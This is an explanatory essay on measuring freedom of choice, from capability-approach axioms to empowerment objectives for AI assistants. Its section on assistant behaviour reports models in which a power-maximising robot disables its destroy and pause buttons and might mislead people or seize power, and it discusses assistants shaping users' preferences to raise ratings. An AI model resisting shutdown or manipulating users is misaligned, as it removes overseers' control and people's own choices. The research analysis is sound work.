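The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that {farm} and {teach} offer equal freedom. Independence keeps them equal when weaving is added to both, so {farm, weave} equals {teach, weave}. Likewise, {weave} equals {cook}, and adding teaching to both makes {teach, weave} equal to {teach, cook}. Steps like these connect every pair of occupations to every other pair, and adding further occupations extends the result to larger sets, so sets of the same size always tie.

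Under strict monotonicity, {farm, weave} ranks above {farm}. Adding teaching to both preserves the order, so {farm, weave, teach} ranks above {farm, teach}. Since all sets of two occupations tie, any three occupations offer more freedom than any two. The same reasoning works for larger sets, so the ranking depends only on the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive".

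Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one leads to ranking sets by the number of options they contain. If the axioms require only that adding a second option not reduce freedom, the ranking must either count options or treat all sets as equal. If independence also applies only when options are added, the ranking may count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Sets of the same size still rank equally in every version, so the crucial axiom is anonymity, which prevents the ranking from considering how good the options are.

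Sen objects that counting options ignores how good they are. He compares a set of three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" with a set of three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Everyone agrees that each option in the first set is better than each option in the second, but by a simple count the two sets offer the same freedom.

Counting options also gives too much weight to trivial variety. Parikh (2024), in *Value and Freedom*, imagines having one Indian restaurant nearby and a six-digit password, while Usha has five Indian restaurants and a three-digit password. Parikh has 1,000,000 combinations of restaurant and password, 200 times as many as Usha's 5,000. But Usha surely has the better choice of places to eat, and few people would envy Parikh's longer password.

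However, most people seem to judge freedom by counting options. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two men whose insurance plans let them recover from surgery in different hospitals. Each hospital had percentage ratings for staff and comfort. When each plan had only one hospital, rated 80 and 80 in one and 60 and 60 in the other, 55 percent said the men had the same freedom of choice, as anonymity requires. When one plan added a terrible hospital, rated 20 and 30, to two good ones, 55 percent said the addition gave that man more freedom.

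Only 25 percent of respondents thought that the terrible hospital made the plan better, while 28 percent thought it made the plan worse. Respondents also compared a plan with three good hospitals to a plan with one hospital that was better than any of them. 73 percent said the three-hospital plan gave more freedom, but 55 percent thought the one-hospital plan was better. Respondents distinguished the amount of freedom from its worth, much as Sen does. An official who counts options may be using "freedom" in its ordinary sense, but she can't conclude from the count that people's lives have improved.

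The same survey gives some support to Nussbaum's view that unused options matter. In 48 percent of the cases that could test it, respondents preferred the plan with more freedom even though it offered no better hospital. Answers about imaginary patients can't prove that choice has value in itself, but they suggest a government that valued only the best option would ignore something many citizens care about.

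### Combining quality and number

An evaluator could combine the two rules, for instance by comparing the best options and using the number of options to break ties. Foster also describes a rule that Sen proposed in 1991, in which the evaluator ranks the options in each set from best to worst and compares the sets place by place. One set offers more only if it is at least as good in every place and better in at least one, with an empty place counting as worst. Under this rule, three excellent options beat three dreadful ones. The rule can't rank every pair of sets, but with five occupations in a strict order of merit, it leaves only about 15 percent of comparisons undecided.

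These combinations avoid the worst results of counting, but they require a ranking of the options. If the evaluator uses the ranking of a woman who has never thought of teaching as something women do, teaching may come last because it was never open to her. Foster also finds the combinations somewhat arbitrary, because they don't explain why options that a person will certainly never choose should count. One explanation is that nobody knows for certain what a person will want.

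### Valuing what a person might want later

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) models a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one of them. Because she may be unsure at the start what she will want later, a set can be worth more to her than any single option in it.

Let s stand for a taste she might turn out to have, p(s) for the probability of that taste, and u_s(x) for the value of option x to her if she has it. The value of a set A is

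V(A) = sum over all tastes s of p(s) × the highest u_s(x) for any x in A

For each taste a person might have, the evaluator finds the value of the best option in the set, then averages these values, weighting each by the probability of that taste. Kenneth Arrow proposed this kind of measure in 1995 for comparing people's freedom.

Suppose a woman may develop either of two tastes:

| Occupation | Value under taste 1 | Value under taste 2 |
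|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10 | 0 |
| Weaving | 6 | 6 |
| Teaching | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a woman can farm or weave, and she is equally likely to have either of two tastes. With taste 1 she will farm, which is worth 10 to her, and with taste 2 she will weave, which is worth 6. The expected value of her best choice, V, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If a college opens and she can also teach, her best choice is worth 10 under either taste, so V rises to 10.

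The measure gives teaching a value even if she ends up farming, because she might have wanted to teach. Adding an option that is worth 0 to her under both tastes, such as picking rags on a rubbish dump, would not change V.

The value of a set of options depends heavily on when she has to choose. If she can wait until she knows her taste, {farm, teach} is worth 10 and {weave} is worth 6. But if she has to enter a trade at fourteen, before she knows her taste, and can't change later, {weave} is the better set. With equal odds of either taste, farming and teaching are each worth 5 on average, while weaving is worth 6. A government can therefore make the same list of occupations more valuable by letting people retrain.

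In Kreps's model, an extra option never makes a set worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for people who would rather not have certain options. Someone saving for school fees, for example, might prefer an account she can't withdraw from before term starts. An evaluator who counted the locked account as a loss of freedom would miss that she gave up early withdrawals to protect something she values more.

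### When the odds reflect a life of constraint

The college raises V from 8 to 10 only if both tastes are equally likely. Suppose the woman grew up in a village where no woman has ever taught. She says she wants to farm, her neighbours say the same, and the evaluator gives taste 1 odds of 0.95. Without the college, V is now

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8

The college raises it to 10. The same new option now adds 0.2 instead of 2, because the measure reflects her adapted preference.

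This could change which project a government funds. Suppose the alternative to the college is a better plough that raises the value of farming from 10 to 11 under taste 1. If the two tastes are equally likely, the plough adds 0.5 and the college adds 2. If the probability of taste 1 is 0.95, the plough adds 0.95 and the college only 0.2, so the government buys ploughs. Women in the next generation then grow up without meeting a woman who teaches, and they give the next evaluator the same answers.

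The odds can also change while the options stay the same. In a district with no college, a radio series about women teachers might move the odds of taste 1 from 0.95 to 0.5. The value of {farm, weave} would fall from 9.8 to 8, although the women could still do everything they could do before. Conversely, an official who persuaded women to want only farming could raise V from 8 to 9.8, nearly as much as by opening the college. An evaluator should therefore use the same odds before and after a programme, and should not let a ministry claim credit for changing them.

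Odds of 0.95 may be right, since the woman may prefer farming and might still prefer it if she had grown up among teachers. The evaluator wants to know what she would want after a fair chance to consider both farming and teaching, but nobody can observe that directly. In the Kolkata experiment, women became somewhat less traditional after being offered paid work, which suggests that the tastes people report before they have an option are an unreliable guide to their tastes afterwards.

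Watching which sets people choose doesn't solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues show that such choices can essentially identify the tastes a person allows for. But Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that, in models of this kind, the choices can't separate her beliefs about her future tastes from the tastes themselves. Suppose taste 2 has odds of 0.05, but its values are 19 times as large, so that weaving is worth 114 and teaching 190. Every set of the three occupations is then worth exactly 1.9 times what it was with equal odds and the original values. The woman would choose the same sets in both cases, so we can't tell from her choices whether she thinks she is unlikely to want to teach, or likely to want it less intensely.

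### Comparing sets without odds

An evaluator who doesn't trust estimates of how likely each taste is can compare sets of options without them. Foster proposes that one set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every taste the person might have. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one taste.

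Adding teaching to {farm, weave} passes this test, because the woman does equally well under taste 1 and better under taste 2. The result is the same whether the evaluator thinks taste 2 has a one in twenty or a one in two chance. Foster shows that his ranking applies exactly when Arrow's comparison gives the same result at all possible odds.

The drawback is that some pairs of sets can't be ranked. If the woman moves to the city and exchanges {farm, weave} for {weave, teach}, she does worse under taste 1 and better under taste 2. The table shows the result under each of the main rules for this change and three others, all starting from {farm, weave}. In the best-option column, her current taste is taste 1.

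| Change | Best option | Counting | V, equal odds | V, taste 1 at 0.95 | Foster's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add teaching | Same | More | 8 to 10 | 9.8 to 10 | More |
| Add rag-picking | Same | More | Same | Same | Same |
| Replace weaving with teaching | Same | Same | 8 to 10 | 9.8 to 10 | More |
| Replace farming with teaching | Worse | Same | Same | 9.8 to 6.2 | No ranking |

For cases like the last one, Foster suggests testing a range of probabilities, as a compromise between testing a single probability and testing every possible one. If p is the probability of taste 1, {farm, weave} is worth 6 + 4p and {weave, teach} is worth 10 − 4p, so the move to the city is a gain if p is below 0.5. People who disagreed about whether p was 0.2 or 0.4 could still agree that her options had improved. If their estimates ran from 0.3 to 0.7, they couldn't say whether her options had improved.

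Sen proposed a stricter test, which requires a single option in one set to be at least as good as everything in the other set under every taste. This makes sense if a person has to choose before she knows what she will want. The test ranks three excellent options above three dreadful ones, but it can't establish that adding teaching to {farm, weave} is an improvement, because no single occupation is best under both tastes. Foster's ranking seems better suited to someone who can choose after she knows what she wants.

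Foster's ranking still depends on which tastes the evaluator considers possible. If she includes only taste 1, teaching adds nothing, and she repeats the village's assumptions in a more extreme form. If she includes every logically possible taste, rag-picking counts as a gain because somebody might like it best. The ranking can then compare two sets only when one contains the other, so she cannot use it to judge the move to the city.

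One solution, which Ferreira and colleagues describe, is to include the preferences that a person could reasonably have. The economist Robert Sugden developed an approach of this kind. A person can reasonably prefer a good apple to a good orange, or the reverse, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer a rotten apple to a good one. The option to teach would then count for a woman who has never considered it, because she could reasonably want to teach. But this approach requires the evaluator to judge which lives are worth wanting.

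### A list with thresholds

Sen writes that weighting different capabilities against each other is "inescapably evaluational", and he thinks the same is true of valuing the set of alternatives. Counting options also involves a value judgement, since it treats rag-picking and teaching as equal. These judgements can be made openly or left implicit in a formula.

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum makes her value judgments openly by calling for a definite list of the capabilities that matter most. With a list and a threshold for each item, an evaluator no longer has to put a value on a person's whole set of capabilities. The evaluator can instead check which thresholds the person can reach now, and which of those she couldn't reach before.

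Suppose a district adopts the standard that women must be able to enter skilled work on equal terms with men, which falls under Nussbaum's heading of control over one's environment. Opening the college to women helps to meet this standard, but permission to pick rags doesn't. This is true even if the woman is content with farming, which she remains free to keep doing, because the standard doesn't depend on how likely she is to want to teach.

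Thresholds also have drawbacks. A programme that brings a woman from far below a threshold to just below it seems to have achieved nothing, so the evaluator should also report how far short people fall. The list does not help to compare two people who are both above every threshold. This suits Nussbaum's aim of defining a minimum, but it makes the list less useful for comparing the options of a doctor and a lawyer.

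The evaluator should also check whether a person can reach all the thresholds at the same time. An evaluator who checked each threshold separately would give full marks to a village where every mother could hold a job or look after her small child, but not both.

Totals can hide losses too. If the number of women above a threshold rises from 70 in 100 to 75, five women may have gained the capability and none lost it, or 20 may have gained it and 15 lost it. For Nussbaum, who treats each person as an end, these are very different results, because the other women's gains don't make up for what the 15 lost. Evaluators therefore need to follow the same women over time and report gains and losses separately.

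For some capabilities, ordinary statistics are good enough. Life expectancy is strictly an achievement, but Sen treats it as an indicator of freedom because almost everyone takes the chance to live longer. In 1984, South Africa's national product was $2,340 per person and its life expectancy was 54 years. The figures for Sri Lanka were $360 and 70 years, and for China $310 and 69 years. Judged by income alone, South Africans had by far the most options of the three populations, but they had the least chance of a long life.

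### What public discussion adds

Somebody still has to choose the list and set the thresholds. If officials do it alone, they may count only the lives they admire. If they copy what local people say they want, adapted preferences can still distort the list, because a village that has never seen a woman teach may leave out skilled work for women.

Public discussion can reduce both risks because it requires people to give reasons, so it can test opinions that a survey would only record. Sen argues that most value judgements depend partly on facts, so people may revise them when they learn more. Someone might say that higher national income always makes a country better off, then withdraw the claim after learning that the poor had become poorer. A father who thinks teaching would ruin his daughter's chances of marriage might change his mind after meeting married teachers.

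Even if discussion leaves people giving skilled work very different weights, they can agree that a college improves a woman's options if it takes nothing away from her. They need to settle weights only when she gains one option and loses another, such as gaining teaching and losing farming, and a rough range may be enough. If they can't agree on a range, the evaluator should report what she gained and what she lost without giving a total.

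If men do most of the talking at a meeting and wives could face consequences at home for disagreeing, a list that everyone approves may only show who has power in the village. Organisers can hold separate meetings for women, let people vote in secret and invite women from elsewhere who have lived in ways nobody in the village has tried. They should also reopen the list after a few years, once some women have used the new options and can say what they think of them.

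## Giving a preference learner options as its objective

A preference learner is an AI system that uses a person's choices, statements or ratings to estimate what she wants, then acts on the estimate. Examples include a video site that recommends films based on what she has watched, and a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers. The designer of such a system faces much the same choice as a development official, which is whether to give people what they seem to want, steer them toward what seems good for them, or widen what they are able to do.

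### How a preference learner works

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, assuming that she chose well or nearly so.

Learning someone's reward function does not by itself make a robot helpful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can learn from watching a man's mornings that he values coffee, but we don't want the robot to want coffee. In their model, now called an assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what she wants. She knows θ, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot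 revises these as it watches her, and picks the action with the highest expected reward for her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same basic set-up, in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the woman and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 to her whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9.

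Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it started with all values of θ equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes the mixed batch, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the behaviour that is best for a person acting alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot what she wants.

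This works well for staples, because she knows what she wants and the robot's help doesn't change it. The game's formal definition assumes both.

### When preferences have adapted

A system can't infer a preference from a choice unless it knows what else the person could have chosen. Suppose a system starts with even odds that a woman would rather farm or teach, and assumes that people pick what they prefer nine times out of ten. It sees her take farm work twice. If it believes that teaching was open to her both times, it now puts the odds that she prefers farming at

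0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99

If no college would have admitted her, she would have taken the farm work whatever she preferred, so the right estimate is still 0.5. In that case, the system has wrongly treated college as an option she turned down, when it was never open to her.

It may then make the mistake harder to discover. An assistant that is 99 percent sure she wants to farm will show her seed prices and farm loans, and won't mention that a college has opened. She goes on farming, and the system counts each season as further evidence that she wants to. Knowing her options would not solve the whole problem, because after years without a chance to teach she may sincerely have stopped wanting to. The assistant would then have correctly estimated an adaptive preference, and would help preserve it.

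Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this difficulty affects any system that treats preferences as fixed targets, because interaction with the system helps to form them. Drawing on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, they point out that learning from a person's demonstrations favours her earlier preferences, while training on ratings she gives afterwards favours her later ones, which the system may have helped to produce. If an assistant can raise its ratings either by serving her better or by changing what she likes, the ratings alone won't show which it did.

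A designer who knows about adaptive preferences might have the system estimate what the woman would want if she had grown up with better opportunities, and pursue that instead. But nobody has data on what she would have wanted, so the estimate has to come from the designer's assumptions or from the choices of other women who seem similar. Suppose the system estimates that she would probably have preferred teaching, so it fills her screen with courses and stops showing her farm loans. It has then made a decision that was hers to make, even if the estimate is right, and if she actually wants to farm, it has hidden loans that could help her do so. Isaiah Berlin worried about officials who claim to know people's true wishes, and the same worry applies to software that talks to the same person every day.

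Several researchers have instead tried to make adding options part of a system's objective by rewarding the system for what the person is able to do.

### Rewarding influence over the future

In machine learning, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced it as a replacement for utility functions that designers had to write case by case. They defined it as the capacity of an information channel:

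empowerment = the highest possible value of I(a; s′)

Here a is an action, s′ is a later state of the world, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. "Highest possible" means the value of I when the agent chooses its actions in the proportions that make I largest. If a person has four buttons and each reliably brings about a different result, this value is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons do the same thing, or if chance alone decides the result, it is zero.

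Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's control over its own surroundings. Later researchers had an assistant maximise the control of the person it was helping. Clearing boxes from her path serves this objective even if the assistant has no information about where she is going.

When every action has a certain result, the measure amounts to counting options, so it ignores what they are worth.

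Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called effective empowerment. It measures the influence that a person's actions have as she actually behaves, not the most influence she could have. This is easier to estimate because a system can observe her behaviour, whereas it has no data on how she would act if she were trying to maximise her influence. The method has four steps:

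1. The assistant records what the person does and which states follow, some soon afterwards and some much later.
2. It learns to predict later states from the current state and her action.
3. It learns to predict them again without knowing her action.
4. It earns a reward when the first prediction fits what happens better than the second, since this means her action made a difference. Rewards in the distant future count for less.

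Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. Let E be a person's effective empowerment, J the average reward she obtains, and β a measure of how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. For a long enough time horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. An assistant that raises E therefore raises the minimum that J can be. The proof assumes that every state of the world can eventually be reached and that the person's objective is equally likely to be any of a very wide range. So J is an average over all the things people might want, and the result guarantees little to a particular woman whose aims are unusual.

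Relying on actual behaviour is a serious weakness when preferences are adaptive. Suppose a woman can farm or weave, each with its own guaranteed result, and there is a 95 percent chance that she farms. Her channel capacity is 1 bit, but her effective empowerment for this choice is only 0.29 bits, because her action is easy to predict. If she had learned never to consider weaving and always farmed, it would be zero, as if she had no alternative.

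Both versions can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. An assistant that maximised the family's influence over future states might try to prevent the birth, which they agree would be unacceptable. They add that someone has to decide whose empowerment counts, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce a system for weakening political opponents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses the same measure to assess how capable AI agents are, so a designer has to make sure that a system increases the user's influence and not its own.

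### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals. Inspired by Sen's capability approach, they instead measure how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if she pursued it. The system needs a model of how the world works and of how she would behave if she had a given goal, including her mistakes and what she expects of other people, but it doesn't need to know which goals she has.

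A goal here is any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. Her goal-attainment capability, C, is the discounted probability that she would reach a given goal if she pursued it. The system calculates it by working backwards from the end:

- C = 1 in any state where the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if it doesn't hold and nothing more can happen.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C in the next state, weighted by probability.

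The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Suppose a woman who wants to be a teacher has a 50 percent chance of getting into college, would certainly qualify if she got in, and can't reapply. Each stage takes one step, and γ is 0.9. Once she is admitted, C is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Before she applies, C is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405.

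Heitzig and Potham then combine all her goals into a single number, her individual power:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C²)

If she can reach either of two goals for certain, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she has four goals and a 50% chance of reaching each, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is 0 bits, the same as if she could reach only one goal for certain.

The formula follows from a set of axioms. Several of them together imply that one should transform each C in the same way and add the results: no goal counts for more than another, a higher C always means more power, goals can be assessed independently, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Another axiom favors reliability by requiring power to increase when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the exponent must be above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring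 that power in unrelated parts of life adds up. If a woman can choose any of four jobs (2 bits) and either of two towns (1 bit), she has eight combinations, or 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham choose an exponent of 2 partly for symmetry, though the axioms don't require it. Someone who fully controls which of four outcomes occurs has 2 bits. If chance decides, with each outcome equally likely, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, which gives −2 bits. They read the two cases as opposites, with the person all-powerful in the first and nature in the second.

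The table compares the measures for a woman who can farm or weave. It uses the values from the earlier example of two tastes, with a 95 percent chance that she has the taste for farming. All outcomes are certain, and only occupations count as goals.

| Change | Expected reward | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A college lets her teach | 9.8 to 10 | 1 to 1.58 bits | Stays at 0.29 bits | 1 to 1.58 bits |
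| She may now pick rags | Stays at 9.8 | 1 to 1.58 bits | Stays at 0.29 bits | 1 to 1.58 bits |
| An assistant persuades her to want only farming | 9.8 to 10 | Stays at 1 bit | 0.29 to 0 bits | Stays at 1 bit |

A system that maximised expected reward would gain as much from the persuasion as from the college. Individual power avoids this, because C depends on what would happen if she pursued a goal, not on whether she wants to. It also reflects conversion factors. If her neighbours would probably stop her from teaching, C for that goal is low, and an assistant has a reason to look for ways she could teach despite them.

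A drawback is that individual power, like channel capacity, treats rag-picking and teaching alike. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, note that expanding a capability doesn't always help people flourish, and give the example of the capability to become a hitman. Heitzig and Potham prefer not to rely on a list of important capabilities, because one is difficult to compile and an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure is distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others, which is the same problem as the six-digit password. One of their remedies is to make every possible state a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states.

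Squaring C also has the drawback, for anyone concerned with deprivation, that an assistant would tend to make likely goals more certain before it worked on goals that are barely within reach. For example, raising a woman's chance of becoming a teacher from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.08 to the sum, but raising her chance of success as a farmer from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32.

Across people, the measure favours those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham define the total as

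P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the worst off. With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people who each have 1 bit can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. This is closer to Nussbaum's concern for each person than an ordinary total would be, though enough gains to a larger group could still outweigh the loss. The formula has an odd consequence for families. With ξ = 1, a single person with 2 bits gives P = 2, but two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, so a birth lowers the total even if the child is as powerful as the parent. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise when a system operates on a very large scale. The formula seems to produce one in a single household.

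### How such an assistant would behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out what a robot would do in several small, artificial situations if it tended to choose actions that increase people's long-term power.

A robot that maximised a woman's power would offer her a limited menu. Suppose she sometimes picks the wrong item, but is e^β times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other. With the exponent of 2, her power is greatest when the menu has about e^β − 1 items, which is six if β is 2. She then gets what she wants about 60 percent of the time. With twenty items she would get it only 28 percent of the time, and her power would be lower. A robot that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many items as it could.

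The robot would also check some orders before carrying them out. In one model, a woman can order either of two irreversible actions, answers the robot's questions wrongly 10 percent of the time, and discounts each step by 1 percent. If her answers conflict, the robot starts again. Her capability for the action she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. It eventually obeys, because a robot that never obeyed would leave her unable to achieve either goal. This is a better way to handle mistakes than overruling her, and it resembles a waiting period before an irreversible operation.

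The results on switching the robot off are less reassuring. In this model, a person has more power while the robot is helping her, and the robot controls whether two buttons work, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because a pause gives her an extra choice and only interrupts its help, while destruction would end its help for good. It disables the pause button too if she seems likely to use it often or would lose a lot of power while the robot was off. In one calculation, where she has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, it allows pausing only if her chance of pausing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

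The robot is protecting her options by taking away one that she may want very much. Government bans on irreversible choices can have the same fault. A woman who would rather manage with 90 bits and no robot should be able to do so. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it could break down at any time, which gives it a reason not to let people depend on it. That would narrow the gap between 100 and 90 bits and weaken the robot's case for resisting destruction. Some of that case would remain, because in their model destroying the robot also ends her choice of whether to pause it.

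They proved these results only for the simple models. They expect, but haven't formally proved, that the robot would share resources fairly and would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they probably wouldn't. Worryingly, they also expect that the robot might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them coordinate, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else.

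### Entitlements and a person's own plan

The problem with the child and the destroy button is that every option counts, regardless of the person's own view of her life. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, consider both her options and her plans. They start from Sen's formula for the capability set Q, which contains all the lives a person could lead, and add two things.

The first is a set of thresholds, one for each basic capability to which everyone is entitled. London and Heidari refer to Nussbaum's list for these capabilities. The lives in Q that meet every threshold form a smaller set, Q\*, which they call her real freedom.

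London and Heidari also add her life plan. Sen's valuation function v(b) gives each life a single number, but theirs gives a list of scores, such as one for career and one for family, because some people refuse to trade one part of life against another. One life beats another if none of its scores is lower and at least one is higher. Her best lives are those that no other life in Q beats. They distinguish this considered plan from her passing preferences (u), such as a drunken wish to text an old boyfriend.

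An AI system may interact with her only if it meets two conditions:

1. It must not empty Q\*. She must still be able to live above every threshold.
2. For each of her best lives, it must leave her one that is at least as good by her own plan.

These conditions allow a couple to have a child they want, even though doing so shrinks their capability set. An assistant that prevented it would violate the second condition. The conditions also distinguish trivial help from meaningful help. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from picking up her phone adds to Q, but for most people the benefit is weak. Help is meaningful if it improves a person's real freedom or her ability to carry out her plan, as when software lets a small-business owner build a website she couldn't have afforded.

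London and Heidari think paternalism is occasionally justified. They describe a man who, absorbed in conversation, steps onto the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. The friend was justified because she knew which train he wanted, he was missing a fact, there was no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm inconvenienced him less than the wrong journey would have. A preference learner that steers a woman toward teaching would fail this test even if it had judged her wishes correctly, because it could tell her about the college instead. London and Heidari also doubt that anyone else's estimate of a person's life plan will usually be accurate enough to act on.

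The two conditions only partly protect someone whose plan has adapted. Suppose a woman can farm, weave or teach, and years of exclusion have left her with a plan in which farming is best by every measure. An assistant that made teaching impossible for her would meet the second condition, because she could still farm. It would also meet the first if farming kept her above every threshold. To protect the option to teach, someone would have to set a threshold that covers it, such as access to skilled work on equal terms with men. London and Heidari treat the life plan as fixed and leave changes to it for later work.

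They also say they don't currently intend anyone to turn the model into code. The model gives ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary for judging a system. A designer who wanted an objective to optimise would still need a way to estimate v.

### Combining options with estimates of what a person wants

An assistant that knew nothing about a woman's goals would be tiresome, because it would put as much effort into helping her become a sailor as into helping with the crop she is trying to save. Heitzig and Potham therefore sketch two ways to combine their measure with a preference learner.

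One approach uses power as a limit. The assistant learns what its user wants and pursues it, as in an assistance game, but it may take an action only if it expects people's total power not to fall over the long run. This would stop it from serving one person by disempowering others. It would not make the assistant mention the college, because leaving her options unchanged satisfies the limit.

The other changes how much each goal counts. The assistant starts with equal weights and shifts them toward the goals the person seems to have. It becomes an ordinary preference learner if it learns fast and forgets slowly, but if it learns slowly or forgets fast, it keeps giving weight to goals she has shown no interest in.

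Suppose an assistant has time for one task. It can help a woman get a farm loan, which raises C for farming from 0.8 to 0.9, or help her apply to college, which raises C for teaching from 0 to 0.6. The squares rise by 0.17 and 0.36. With equal weights, the assistant helps with the application. If it gives farming a weight of 0.95 and teaching 0.05, the weighted gains are 0.16 and 0.02, and it helps with the loan. It switches to the loan when the weight on farming passes about 0.68. If she is interested in farming because she has never had alternatives, the mixed design reintroduces the original problem.

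A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight. If the weight on teaching never fell below a third, the assistant would still help with the application. Giving every conceivable goal a minimum weight would bring back the problem with the sailor, so the designer would have to choose which goals get one, and a list like Nussbaum's is an obvious place to start. The minimum would also work against a woman who has considered teaching and still wants the loan. She should be able to tell the assistant this and have it act on her choice.

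Kanwal and Tran propose that the less confident the system is in its estimate of a person's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future. They add other limits, including one on how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences and a ban on making her factual beliefs less accurate. They leave open how to measure most of these things.

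The proposal works well for a new user or someone who keeps changing her mind, but badly for the people Sen worried about, whose preferences can be entirely consistent. If a woman has said for thirty years that she wants only to farm, the system has every reason to be confident that this is her preference. Limiting the system's influence on her doesn't help either if that influence is measured against how she would have developed without the system. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such a baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

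The system's confidence should therefore depend on what she has had the chance to try, as well as on how consistently she has chosen. Thirty years of farming in a district with no college are weak evidence of whether she would like to teach. An assistant could run a small version of the Kolkata job experiment by telling her about a free trial lesson and how she could get there. If she goes and still prefers farming, the assistant has a much better reason to arrange the loan.

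## How option-expanding AI assistants perform and fail

Researchers have tested a few assistants that try to widen what people can do without guessing what they want. Most of the tests use simulated people in small artificial worlds, and the main test with real users involves computer programming. The assistants often help, but these tests can't show how the assistants would treat someone whose preferences have adapted to deprivation.

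### A coding assistant that stops early

Many programmers use an assistant that suggests the next piece of code, which they can accept or ignore. A long suggestion may save typing, but it may also commit the programmer to a design she didn't want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer.

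They cut existing programs at random points and worked out how much of the remaining text a language model could have predicted. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rule for the length of a suggestion is

i\* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens) < η

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole run of i tokens, given the program so far, and η is a threshold the designers choose. They then trained the assistant to suggest exactly that run.

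Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The probability of the whole run falls with each token, from 0.99 to 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55. If η is 0.32, the probability has to stay above about 0.8, so the suggestion ends after three tokens and the programmer writes the fourth.

The rule is a rough substitute for effective empowerment, which measures how much influence a person's actions have, given how she actually behaves. An action that everyone can predict carries little information about the future. If the assistant takes over such actions, the person sooner reaches the points where her choice makes a difference.

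Ellis and colleagues first had another language model play the programmer on 554 competition problems. In each round it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. It solved on average 192 percent more problems with assistants trained by the rule than with an assistant that had ordinary training on the same programs. The model playing the programmer had written those programs, which may have made it unusually easy to predict. But assistants trained by the rule still did better than the comparison assistants when a different model played the programmer.

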